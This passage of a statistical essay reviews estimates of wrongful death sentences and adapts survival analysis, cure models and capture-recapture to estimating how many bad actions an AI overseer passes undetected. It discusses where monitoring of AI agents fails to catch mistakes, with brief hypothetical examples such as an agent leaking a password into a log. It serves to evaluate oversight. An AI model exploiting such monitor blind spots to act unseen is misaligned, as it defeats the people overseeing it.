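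$$2.2\% + 0 \times 23.8\% + (2 \times 2.2\%) \times 48.3\% \approx 4.3\%$$

The paper reports 4.4%, presumably from unrounded inputs, with an interval of 3.4% to 5.3%. Using a factor of 1.77 instead of 2 gives 4.1%, the same as the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

The paper describes these factors as multiples of the population average, which sounds like a strong assumption. But the average in question is 2.2%, the figure that counts no exonerations among the people who left. A factor of 1.77 means that 3.9% of resentenced people would have been exonerated, slightly less than the 4.1% estimated for everyone. The calculation therefore does not require resentenced people to be unusually likely to be innocent. Putting other values into the same formula shows how much depends on them:

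| Assumed exoneration chance for resentenced people, had they stayed | Estimate for everyone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 6.6% | 5.4% |

The evidence about resentenced people is mostly anecdotal. Gross and colleagues cite judges and governors who openly say that doubts about guilt can justify reversing or commuting a sentence. Interviews with jurors in capital cases also showed that lingering doubt about guilt was the best available predictor of a life sentence rather than death, which suggests that people in the system act on such doubts.

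Other reasons for leaving death row have less to do with innocence. The Marshall Project's *How The Death Penalty At 50 Is Far More Broken Than We Knew* (2026) mentions Supreme Court rulings against executing people who were under 18 at the time of the crime or who have intellectual disabilities, as well as reversals after defence lawyers fell asleep at trial. Those reversals are procedural, but an innocent person can be convicted because their lawyer slept.

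There could also be a bias in the other direction. After a reversal, prosecutors sometimes offer a life sentence in return for a guilty plea. A guilty defendant has more reason to accept than an innocent one with a good chance of acquittal, so those who accept may be guilty more often than average. It's hard to say how these effects balance out. It seems reasonable to assume that resentenced people are innocent about as often as average, and that is enough to support an estimate of about 4%.

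### Guilty people among the exonerated

Even a perfect correction for censoring would estimate the share of people who would be exonerated, which may differ from the share who are innocent. In simulations by Gross and colleagues, the estimate fell in proportion to the share of exonerated people who were guilty, to 3.7% if 10% were guilty and 3.3% if 20% were.

When they wrote, they knew of one exonerated person who had turned out to be guilty, and that case had been reclassified. That person appears to be Timothy Hennis. North Carolina sentenced him to death in 1986 and exonerated him in 1989, but the US military sentenced him to death again in 2010 on the same facts (Baumgartner, 2026, *US Death-Sentence Census, 1972–2025*).

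In 2018 the law professor Paul Cassell, in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate*, argued that the problem is much bigger. The Death Penalty Information Center's list includes anyone acquitted of the crime that put them on death row, which he considers too weak a test of innocence. He cites Jay Smith, the Pennsylvania defendant whom Scalia had also named, and three others. Appeal courts threw out the convictions of John Skelton in Texas, Steven Smith in Illinois and Robert Cox in Florida for insufficient evidence. In Skelton's and Cox's cases, the judges also said there was a strong suspicion of guilt.

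Cassell is right that these decisions don't establish innocence, but they don't establish guilt either. He calls for a significant downward adjustment but does not say how large. If all four men were guilty and among the 117, they would make up 3.4% of the exonerations, and removing them would lower the estimate from 4.1% to about 4.0%. The estimate would fall below 3% only if more than a quarter of the exonerated people were guilty. That is possible, since Cassell offers his cases as illustrations and not as a full count, but four examples are far too few to show it.

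Innocent people who never win exoneration cause an error in the other direction. The 4.1% figure equals the rate of innocence only if every innocent prisoner who stays under threat for 21.4 years gets a serious legal campaign and wins. Gross and colleagues made this assumption because they had no better data. They argue that the 216 prisoners who stayed longer than 21.4 years probably include more innocent people than the 107 exonerated under threat include guilty ones. This is plausible, but if 10% of the 107 (about 11 people) were guilty, more than about 5% of the 216 would have to be innocent for the argument to hold.

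Some innocent people take longer than 21.4 years to clear their names. Gross describes the case of Ricky Jackson and the brothers Ronnie and Wiley Bridgeman, who were sentenced to death in Ohio in 1975 on the testimony of a 12-year-old. In 2014 the witness told a court that everything he had said was a lie. A man named Wright, sentenced to death in Delaware in 1992, became the 203rd person on the Death Penalty Information Center's list. The list had 144 people in 2014, so Wright was added later and must also have waited more than 21.4 years.

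These late discoveries are one reason for calling the estimate conservative. Another is the assumption in the competing-risks test that no executed person would have been exonerated. The researchers also believe that resentenced people are innocent more often than the 4.1% figure requires. Their argument for a lower bound is good but not conclusive. It could fail if the list contains many guilty people or if resentenced people are innocent much less often than the researchers believe.

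A reviewer suggested an alternative model that doesn't assume every innocent prisoner gets a campaign. It would give only some prisoners a chance of exoneration, and would estimate the error rate by assuming that innocence is unrelated to removal from death row. Gross and colleagues considered this a valuable test of their findings but said it needed more complete data.

### Newer trials and later exonerations

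Cassell's second objection is that the estimate describes old trials. DNA testing before trial now clears suspects who would once have been convicted. He also points to better forensic science and to the recording of interrogations, which at least 22 states required by the mid-2010s, up from two in 2003. He concludes that the 4.1% estimate would have to be noticeably lower to describe current error rates.

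Gross and colleagues had already addressed the point about DNA testing. Such testing is useful mainly in rape investigations, and only 18 of 142 death row exonerations (13%) had come from DNA testing after conviction. Even if pre-trial testing now prevented every such error, the estimate would fall only to about 3.6%. They found no specific evidence that the error rate had changed, though they acknowledged that the number and distribution of death sentences had changed dramatically. Cassell lists many reforms that should help but does not measure their effect on death sentences, so it is unclear how much lower the current rate is.

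More recent counts don't settle the question either. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence* page now lists at least 203 exonerations since 1973. Baumgartner's census contains 9,052 death sentences from June 1972 to the end of 2025. The Marshall Project analyzed these data and found that judges had freed about 1 in 50 people because of evidence of innocence, so the share has risen from 1.6% to roughly 2%.

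The 4.1% estimate describes a hypothetical world in which everyone sentenced to death stays under threat of execution. In reality, most people leave death row, so the raw share exonerated, about 2%, is better compared with the competing-risks figure of 2.2%, which is close to it. The raw share could stay near 2% forever even if exactly 4.1% were innocent, so its failure to approach 4.1% doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

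Repeating the analysis with the new census would be a more informative test. The census records when each person was sentenced to death, left death row and, if applicable, was exonerated. It would add 21 years of observation and greatly strengthen the later part of the estimate. More than 2,000 people are on death row today, and over a quarter of them have been there for more than 30 years.

Researchers would have to supplement the census, though, to determine who was under threat of execution and when. It records the first death sentence and the final outcome, but not any reversals and new sentences in between, or when the proceedings behind an exoneration began. The threat has also become less clear because governors have halted executions in California and Pennsylvania, where more than 700 people are on death row. Their cases may no longer receive the same scrutiny as those of prisoners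 with an execution date.

### Why 4.1% does not apply to other groups

The estimate covers everyone sentenced to death, and the rate may be quite different among those who are executed. If 4.1% of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 had been innocent, more than 50 innocent people would have been executed. Gross and colleagues don't believe this happened, because officials try much harder to avoid executing innocent people than to avoid keeping them in prison. They still consider it all but certain that several of those executed were innocent.

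Innocence may be more common among people convicted of capital murder who were not sentenced to death than among those who were, since jurors with doubts may tend to choose life imprisonment. Fewer than half of capital murder convictions lead to a death sentence, for example 49% in Missouri, 31% in New Jersey and 29% in Philadelphia.

Gross and colleagues declined to give a figure for other crimes. Authorities are under more pressure to solve murders than most other crimes, and are more willing to pursue difficult cases with weak evidence. This could make false convictions more common for murder than for robbery or assault, but the researchers knew of no data that would confirm or refute this.

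Three years later, Gross wrote that the 4.1% suggests a rate of "one to several percent" for other violent felonies. He gave no calculation for this extrapolation, and the objections in the 2014 paper still apply to it. Cassell's own estimate for violent crime is far below 1%, partly because in many assault cases nobody disputes who was involved. The death row data can't show which estimate is closer, because they contain no information about how often police and prosecutors accuse the wrong person of a robbery or an assault.

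## Applying survival analysis to an AI overseer's decisions

A company that keeps good records can do the same calculation for its overseer's decisions that Gross and colleagues did for death sentences. The adaptation below is new and untested. The arithmetic is easy to adapt, but the method needs much longer follow-up than an AI company is likely to have.

### Setting up the data

To estimate missed errors, the analyst follows every item that one version of the overseer passed, including the great majority that nobody has questioned. In the running example, that version passed 197,210 actions. The analyst measures time for each action from the moment the overseer passed it.

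The event being timed is a confirmed discovery that the action was bad. Cases where a user undoes the action are easier to count, but people also undo acceptable actions. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) shows how much the definition of the event can matter. In 120 software projects, half of all lines were deleted within 3.0 years, but the figure fell to 1.3 years if lines that developers had only moved or rewritten also counted as deleted.

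The analyst also needs a rule for when scrutiny of an action ends. Independent censoring, which the Kaplan-Meier estimator requires, is more plausible for some endings than for others:

| What ends scrutiny | Could it depend on whether the action was bad? |
|---|---|
| The study reaches its closing date | No |
| The company deletes all logs after a fixed period | No, but delays longer than that period become invisible |
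| The company retires the AI model | Yes, if the model's mistakes were the reason |
| The review team moves to other work | Yes, if it left because this work looked sound |
| Developers delete the code that the action produced | Yes, if they deleted it because it was faulty |

The calculation should include an action only while someone could still find a mistake in it. Gurov at first mistakenly counted lines of code as still open to deletion for an average of three years after developers had rewritten them. Similarly, counting actions after their logs are gone would make the estimated hazard of discovery too low.

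Deleting logs also limits what the company can ever learn. Suppose it keeps each log for six months, nobody can confirm a mistake without its log, and the hazard is 2% a month. Then only about 11% of missed errors will surface before their logs are deleted, even if the company collects data for ten years.

Mistakes often come in groups, since one confused agent session can produce dozens of bad actions that surface together. Treating them as independent makes the estimate look more precise than it is. In Gurov's data, nine of fifteen effects looked statistically significant only when lines were treated as independent.

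### Decisions that are never found wrong

In a study of deaths, everyone dies eventually. Most of an overseer's decisions are right, however, so nobody will ever discover a mistake in them. Cancer researchers had a similar problem with patients whose treatment had cured them and who would never relapse. Torrini, Amico and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models*, trace the usual solution, the mixture cure model, to papers by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. Applied to an overseer, it becomes

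$$F(t) = p\,G(t)$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of all passed items in which somebody discovers an error within time $t$, $p$ is the share of all passed items that contain an error, and $G(t)$ is the probability that a missed error surfaces within time $t$. The earlier $q$ is the average of $G$ over the missed errors, evaluated at each error's current age.

The dates can't show whether an action with no known mistake is acceptable or contains a mistake that hasn't been discovered yet, so the model has to infer $p$ from the pattern of discoveries over time.

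### How long the follow-up has to be

Suppose the 200 missed errors in the running example are spread evenly over the year and each has a discovery hazard of 2% a month. The expected number of discoveries by the end of the year is

$$200 \times \left(1 - \frac{1 - e^{-0.02 \times 12}}{0.02 \times 12}\right) \approx 22$$

With 400 missed errors and a hazard of 1% a month, the same formula gives about 23 discoveries. The miss rate is 20% in one case and 33% in the other, but the number of discoveries differs by only one, which is far less than random variation. Even 4,000 missed errors with a hazard of 0.1% a month would produce only 24. Early on, we can estimate little more from the data than the number of missed errors multiplied by the hazard, which is 4 a month in all three cases.

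The Kaplan-Meier estimator doesn't solve this, because it estimates only how many mistakes surface within 12 months of the decision. It would raise the count from the 22 known mistakes to about 43, but it would give only about 45 even if there were 400 missed errors.

More time does eventually separate the two cases. The table shows how many of the first year's mistakes the company should expect to know about if it keeps looking equally hard:

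| End of year | 200 missed errors, 2% a month | 400 missed errors, 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 23 |
| 2 | 60 | 66 |
| 3 | 90 | 103 |
| 5 | 132 | 167 |
| 10 | 179 | 272 |

An analyst who doesn't know the hazard has to infer it from how quickly discoveries slow down. With 200 missed errors, the company would expect 38 discoveries in the second year and 30 in the third. A drop of that size could easily happen by chance even if the underlying discovery rate were constant. In that case, the data would put no upper limit on how many mistakes remain hidden.

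In general, follow-up must last longer than the longest possible discovery delay. Maller and Zhou proved that the Kaplan-Meier estimate at the end of follow-up approaches $p$ in large samples only if this condition holds, according to *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). With a constant hazard it never strictly holds, because a few mistakes can take arbitrarily long to surface. The tutorial also describes a looser rule, under which the share of eventual cases still to come, divided by the share of everyone with no event so far, must be below 5%. For an overseer the divisor is almost exactly 1, so follow-up must be long enough for about 95% of missed errors to surface. This takes 12.5 years at a hazard of 2% a month and 25 years at 1%.

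The tutorial also gives an example in which follow-up was long enough, a study that followed 261 leukaemia patients for up to 7.3 years. It counted death, relapse or failure of the initial treatment as an event. The last event came at 4.6 years, so the final 2.7 years had none, while the 2.7 years before the last event had 19. If events had continued at anything like that rate, such a long gap would have been very unlikely. The 19 events also meet the test's minimum of 10 for the earlier period, so the test supports the conclusion that about a third of the patients would never have an event.

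The overseer's first year would fail this test. The slowest of the 22 discoveries would typically take nearly ten months, leaving a gap of about two months before follow-up ends. Only about three discoveries would fall in the two months before that gap.

Even large medical registries can have too little follow-up. In *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) studied 30,743 prostate cancer patients with at most 6.9 years of follow-up. They estimated that 17.4% had died of the disease by then and, from a fitted model, that 23.1% eventually would. It would take 8.8 years of follow-up to get within five percentage points of the final figure, and 27 years for all but 0.5% of the eventual deaths to occur.

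These projections assume that the discovery curve keeps a particular mathematical shape beyond the last observation, an assumption the data can't test. According to the tutorial, researchers who fitted cure models to six cancer trials at an early and a later date found that the early estimates of average survival could be much too high or much too low. The error in the cure fraction is more predictable, because short follow-up usually makes too many people look cured. It would likewise make an overseer look too accurate.

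### Mistakes that nothing would reveal

The survival model assumes that every mistake would surface if people kept looking long enough. This is doubtful even on death row, where innocent prisoners usually have lawyers and a strong reason to keep contesting their convictions.

A bad action that an overseer passed may have nobody pressing for a review. If an agent copies a password into a log file that no attacker ever reads, the user may never learn of it. The same goes for a subtly wrong figure in a report that nobody checks. Some mistakes therefore have a hazard of zero. If only a share $c$ of missed errors can ever surface, the model becomes

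$$F(t) = p\,c\,G(t)$$

and even unlimited follow-up yields only the product $pc$. With $p$ at 0.10% and $c$ at one half, the curve would level off at 0.05%. An overseer with half as many mistakes, all of them discoverable, would produce exactly the same curve. The estimate is best read as a lower limit on the error share, provided that the discoveries are genuine and the end of scrutiny is unrelated to mistakes.

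Information from outside the discovery process can improve a model's estimates. In the hospital trial that Torrini and colleagues analysed, discharge could show that a patient had recovered and was no longer at risk of the event being studied. Adding this information to the model made its estimates more precise. Carefully checking an action that an overseer passed would provide similar information, because it shows whether the action was acceptable without waiting for something to go wrong.

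### When the search or the overseer changes

The calculation also assumes that the hazard depends on a decision's age, not on the calendar date. A sudden search through old logs, like the reviews at AI companies in 2026, violates this assumption because it raises the hazard for decisions of every age at once.

Suppose the company in the running example runs such a search at the end of the year and finds half of the 178 missed errors still undiscovered, raising the number known from 22 to 111. The Kaplan-Meier estimator would now put the total at about 300, although there are only 200. The estimate is too high because the search reached January's actions when they were nearly a year old and December's when they were a few days old, and the estimator combines the results as if every action had gone through twelve such searches in its first year.

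The simplest fix is to end follow-up the day before the search and analyse the search separately, as a single check with its own chance of finding a mistake.

A search that tails off can instead make it look as if almost all mistakes have been found. If reviewers examine actions for three months and then only wait for complaints, discoveries will fall after the third month and the curve will flatten, even if many mistakes remain. Yuen and Musta (2024) warn in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* that judging whether follow-up is long enough by how flat the curve looks can lead to overestimating the share cured.

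Mudunkotuwa and colleagues examined a trial that monitored 48 transplant patients actively for one year and then relied on less systematic reports. The data up to one year supported the idea that some patients were cured, but the full data, which ran to 1.6 years, gave little support for it. The researchers suspected that a change in the quality of reporting explained the difference, though with so few patients it is hard to be sure.

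Each new version of the overseer has its own $p$ and perhaps its own $G$, so if the company changes versions every three months, no version will have many discovered mistakes. An analyst can gain precision by assuming that all versions' mistakes surface at the same speed, but a better overseer may avoid the obvious mistakes and make only those that surface slowly. The number of known mistakes would then fall faster than the actual number.

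Checking separately whether each version has had enough follow-up is also difficult. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) points out that a simple test which every group must pass is too strict to be very useful. The paper offers a more powerful test, but it assumes that late events do not become more frequent over time. A retrospective search would violate this assumption too.

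An upgrade to breast-screening software helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already catching. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms for cancer risk. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. Among cancers found only after a negative screening, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Similarly, a new overseer's results on the 800 bad actions that the old one caught may be a poor guide to its performance on the 200 that the old one missed.

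A company might want to watch its discovery curve on a dashboard and react to any change, but ordinary confidence intervals are not designed for repeated checking. In simulations reported in *Anytime-valid inference for conditional hazard and survival functions with streaming data* (Musta and Patilea, 2026), a standard confidence band failed in about half of the data streams when it was checked repeatedly. The paper derives wider bands that remain approximately valid under constant checking.

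### Lists that contain only discovered mistakes

Public incident databases list the mistakes that people have found, but not the decisions in which nobody has found any. Statisticians call this right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) distinguishes it from censoring, where a case is in the data but its history is incomplete.

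A well-known example is a set of 295 American AIDS cases caused by blood transfusions, which *Stress-strength reliability estimation for type-1 pathway generated exponential distribution* (2023) reanalyses. The data include only people diagnosed before July 1986. Someone infected in 1984 was included only if the disease appeared within about two years, so short delays are overrepresented.

In an overseer's records, this effect can make mistakes seem to surface much sooner than they do. In the running example, with a hazard of 2% a month, the true mean delay is 50 months, but the mean among mistakes known at the end of the first year would be 3.8 months. With a hazard of 1%, the true mean is 100 months, and the mean among known mistakes would be 3.9 months. Anyone looking only at the known mistakes would conclude that mistakes surface in about four months on average, and that nearly all of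 those from the first half of the year are already known.

The standard correction compares each delay only with the delays that could have been observed. If mistake $i$ surfaced after a delay of $d_i$, and the list closed $w_i$ after the decision, its contribution to the likelihood is

$$\frac{g(d_i)}{G(w_i)}$$

where $g$ is the probability density of the delay. The error share $p$ cancels out of this expression, so a list of discovered mistakes contains no information about how common mistakes are. It can reveal something about how quickly they surface, but only for delays shorter than the longest $w_i$.

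The correction works best when most delays are short compared with the period observed. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020) reports that the correction raised the estimated mean incubation period for 65 early COVID-19 cases from 3.49 to 4.69 days.

Truncation also makes recent months look better than older ones. In the running example, the company would expect to know of 3.4 mistakes from January but only 0.2 from December, although the overseer's error rate was the same in both months. Health agencies see the same false decline in case counts when recent cases have not yet been reported. According to *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Dutch public health institute are among those that publish corrected figures.

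Their method, known as nowcasting, uses earlier periods to estimate what fraction of cases has usually arrived after a given delay, then scales up the recent counts. To predict how many of December's mistakes will surface within 12 months, the company would multiply the number known at the end of the year by about 21. The estimate would average 3.6, which is correct, but the number known will almost always be zero or one, so the estimate will almost always be 0 or about 21. Nowcasting is therefore more useful when an overseer makes many mistakes that surface within weeks.

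### Counting mistakes within a fixed window

An alternative is to count only the mistakes that surface within a fixed time after the decision, without estimating the total. Breast screening programmes do this with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next scheduled one. Interval cancers resemble missed errors more closely than wrongful convictions do, because the screening may have passed something it should have flagged.

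A fair comparison requires every decision to have had the full window. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule for models that predict disease from medical records. For a prediction covering $n$ years, the data should run for at least $n$ years after the latest record. Otherwise the model may learn to recognise recent records, from changes in equipment for instance, and confuse short follow-up with the patient's risk. A company that trains a model on its known mistakes could have the same problem if its log formats change over time.

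Some interval cancers are not mistakes, because the tumour was not visible at the screening. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reports that radiologists who re-examine the old images classify about 20 to 25% of interval cancers as missed. It also cites a Dutch review of 800 cases in which the missed share was 31% for cancers from the first year after screening and 19% for those from the second, so a longer window adds proportionally fewer misses.

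These classifications are uncertain. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) judged 17% of 46 interval cancers to be clear misses and 41% to have shown nothing that warranted a recall, with the rest in between. Earlier reviews had estimated the share missed at anywhere from 4% to 40%. Houssami and Hunter also cite a pilot study in which reviewers were more likely to call images suspicious when they knew the images came from women with interval cancers. Knowing that an action later caused damage may influence a reviewer in the same way, so it seems sensible to mix such actions with ordinary ones and hide the outcomes.

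A window also leaves out mistakes that surface after it ends. Radiologists in one Dutch programme therefore check whether cancers found in the next screening round were already visible in the previous one, as *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* describes.

The count still depends on how hard people look. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial in which Swedish researchers used an AI program to identify 1,315 women with negative mammograms but a high risk of cancer, and compared those who had an additional MRI scan with those who did not. The scans reduced interval cancers by 19.4 per 1,000 women. They did not change how many cancers the earlier mammograms had missed, but a count of interval cancers would suggest that the mammograms had become more accurate.

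### The MASAI trial

The largest recent study of this kind is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each one. In the other group, an AI program used its risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read the images, and it marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers then counted interval cancers for two years:

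| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

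The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval is an 18% increase, so the trial showed that AI support was not unacceptably worse. It did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

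Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, so the corresponding miss rates are 19.5% and 26.2%. Both rates count only the misses that surfaced within two years, and the trial's figures suggest there were more. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than the control group's radiologists did. Because assignment was random, those radiologists presumably missed about that many additional cancers. Yet the control group had only about 0.2 more interval cancers per 1,000. On this rough calculation, only about 15% of the additional misses surfaced within two years, although chance could have changed that figure a lot. The others may have surfaced at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused symptoms.

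The comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than either group's miss rate, because a missed cancer was equally likely to be diagnosed later in both. A company could compare two overseers this way by assigning actions to them at random and counting the missed errors that surface within, say, six months. If a missed error is equally likely to surface whichever overseer missed it, the unknown probability of discovery cancels out of the ratio of the two counts.

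Such a comparison would need many actions, though. If the 200,000 actions in the running example were split between two equally good overseers, each would have about 11 known mistakes by the end of the year, and the 95% interval for their ratio would run from roughly 0.4 to 2.3. Matching MASAI's precision would take about 1.6 million actions.

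## Estimating undiscovered mistakes from overlapping searches

Discovery dates are little help in evaluating an overseer during its first year, but two searches of the same decisions can give an estimate of its undiscovered mistakes within days. The more the two searches' findings overlap, the fewer mistakes are probably left. Capture-recapture calculates the estimate from this overlap, but the result can be badly wrong when the searches tend to find the same mistakes.

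### From the overlap to a total

Suppose two teams separately search the actions an overseer approved. The first team finds 60 mistakes and the second finds 40, with 20 on both lists, so together they found 80 different mistakes.

The first team found 20 of the second team's 40 mistakes, or half. If it was just as good at finding mistakes in general, it found half of them all. Since it found 60, there must be about 120. Write $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the lengths of the two lists, $m$ for the number of mistakes on both and $N$ for the unknown total. Then $m/n_2$ should be about equal to $n_1/N$, which gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

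$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{20} = 120$$

The overlap supplies the missing discovery probability $q$, which is 50% for the first search and 20/60, or 33%, for the second. The formula also gives the number of undiscovered mistakes directly. Multiplying the 40 that only the first team found by the 20 that only the second team found, then dividing by the 20 that both found, gives 40 undiscovered mistakes.

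With a small overlap, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate tends to be too high, and with no overlap it does not exist. Chapman's version corrects for this:

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{61 \times 41}{21} - 1 \approx 118$$

The usual 95% interval around this estimate runs from about 90 to 146. If the overseer had also caught 800 bad actions, its miss rate would be about 13%, compared with 9% when counting only the 80 known mistakes.

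Precision depends mainly on the size of the overlap. In the running example of 200 missed errors, two independent searches that each found 20 would be expected to share only two. Chapman's formula would give 440 if the overlap were zero, 220 if it were one, 146 if it were two and 87 if it were four, and none of these overlaps would be surprising. Each search would have to find about a quarter of the errors before the standard error fell to about a fifth of the total.

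### Fish, drug users and software defects

The method comes from counting animals. Biologists mark and release a first catch, then count the marked animals in a second catch. *Counting the uncounted* (2026), a study of killings in Guatemala from 1978 to 1995, cites a 1905 fisheries report by Hjort and Petersen. Researchers who study hidden groups of people, such as drug users or victims of political violence, use lists of names instead of catches.

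The closest precedent for checking an overseer is software inspection, where reviewers look for faults in other people's work. In 1992 Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as a catch. They studied 13 reviews of software requirements and designs, but did not know the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later ran experiments with four requirements documents, each containing 15 to 29 defects that the researchers had put back in, so they could compare the estimates with the true counts. This history comes from *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026).

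No published study appears to apply capture-recapture to exonerations. *Measuring Innocence* (Zalman and Norris, 2021) reviewed virtually every estimate of the American wrongful conviction rate and sorted them into five groups by method, none of which is capture-recapture. The nearest use in criminal justice seems to be *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, which compared official death records for 2015 with The Counted, a list based on news reports. The official records attributed only about 45% of the matched deaths to law enforcement. If the two lists are independent, the official records capture the same share of all law-enforcement-related deaths.

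Someone could compare lists of exonerations in the same way. As Zalman and Norris note, the National Registry of Exonerations had 2,768 cases in April 2021, while Forejustice, a less carefully vetted list, had 5,253 from 1989 to 2020. The overlap between them could be used to estimate the number of exonerations but not the number of wrongful convictions, because innocent people who are never exonerated cannot appear on either list. Similarly, comparing two public databases of AI incidents could only show how many incidents have become public.

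### When some mistakes are harder to find

The calculation goes wrong if the mistakes that one search finds are also easier for the other to find. Suppose an overseer has passed 100 bad actions that are easy to recognise and 200 that are hard. Each search finds half of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, and neither team knows what the other has found. The expected numbers are:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
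|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Each search finds | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Both searches find | 25 | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| Neither search finds | 25 | 180.5 | 205.5 |

The estimate is 60 × 60 / 25.5, or about 141, less than half the true 300. It implies that about 47 mistakes remain undiscovered, but the true number is about 206. The teams worked separately, but their lists overlap heavily because both consist mostly of mistakes that are easy to find.

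If both searches have the same chance of finding any given mistake, and this chance varies between mistakes, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{CV}^2}$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the chance of discovery divided by its mean. In the example the mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so the estimate is 300/2.125, or 141 again. For mistakes that no search could ever find, the chance is zero, and the method leaves them out entirely.

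Analysing the easy and hard mistakes separately would fix the problem in principle, giving 50 × 50 / 25 = 100 easy mistakes and 10 × 10 / 0.5 = 200 hard ones. But the two searches would share no hard mistakes about 60% of the time. An analyst may also have seen too few hard mistakes to tell which features make them hard to find.

The bias disappears if at least one of the two searches is equally likely to find every mistake, however strongly the other favours easy ones. A thorough check of randomly chosen actions comes close to meeting this condition, but a keyword search or a collection of complaints does not.

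Searches can also depend on each other directly. If the second team reads the first team's report before starting, or both teams use the same AI tool, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If the teams specialise in different kinds of mistakes, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Suppose there are 150 database mistakes and 150 network mistakes. The first team finds half of the database mistakes and a tenth of the network mistakes, and the second team does the reverse. Each finds 90, but only 15 are on both lists, so the estimate is 540 instead of 300.

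Searches for an overseer's mistakes seem more likely to overlap too much than too little. A reviewer, an automated scan and the customer can all easily notice an action that deletes the customer's files, but all three may miss a subtly wrong calculation. The two-list estimate is therefore best treated as a rough lower limit, unless the searches were specialised or the lists contain errors.

### Errors in the lists

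*Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) gives three standard assumptions. The group must not change between the searches, analysts must be able to match records of the same member, and within each search every member must have the same chance of inclusion. Even small matching errors can change the result a lot.

In the first example, suppose the teams described 4 of their 20 shared mistakes so differently that the analyst failed to match them. The measured overlap would be 16, and the estimate would be 150 instead of 120. If the analyst instead wrongly matched 4 pairs of different mistakes, the measured overlap would be 24 and the estimate 100.

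*Probabilistic linkage of multiple data sources*, a study of drug users in England, shows that missed matches can matter in real data. It estimated that 17,544 records matched between community treatment and prison, but only 13,731 were exact matches. Using only the exact matches would raise a two-list estimate by 28%. An overseer's records should allow better matching, provided every action has a unique identifier and each search reports it, not just a description.

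False reports also inflate the estimate, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. If 12 of the first team's 60 findings were not mistakes, the correct estimate would be 48 × 40 / 20, or 96, instead of 120. When only one list contains false reports, multiplying the estimate by the share of that list's entries that are genuine corrects the error.

Takamatsu and colleagues measured how large this factor can be for automated searches, using a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from which volunteers were deleting statements that appeared to be unused. They compared two simple text searches with a compiled index of each statement's actual uses across 1,000 files. About 82% of one search's matches and 87% of the other's were genuine, so the capture-recapture estimates were too high by factors of 1.22 and 1.14. The size of this error follows from the arithmetic,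 but the experiment shows how many false matches a plausible search can produce.

Somebody therefore has to confirm each finding before it is counted. Otherwise, an AI reviewer that reports many doubtful cases could make it look as if hundreds of mistakes remain. In a particular study, this error might cancel the one that arises because some mistakes are easier to find than others, but nobody could tell from the counts whether it had.

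### Three or more searches

With two searches, the data contain no information about whether the searches are independent. A third search provides some. Among the mistakes that the third search found, the analyst knows how many the first two both found, how many only one of them found, and how many neither found. This is enough to calculate the odds ratio between the first two searches:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{both found} \times \text{neither found}}{\text{only the first found} \times \text{only the second found}}$$

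An odds ratio of 1 means that the searches are independent, and a higher value means that they tend to find the same mistakes.

Log-linear models use this information. Let $i$, $j$ and $k$ be 1 if the first, second and third search found a mistake, and 0 if not. The model for the expected number of mistakes in each combination is

$$\log \mu_{ijk} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 i + \beta_2 j + \beta_3 k + \beta_{12}\,ij + \beta_{13}\,ik + \beta_{23}\,jk$$

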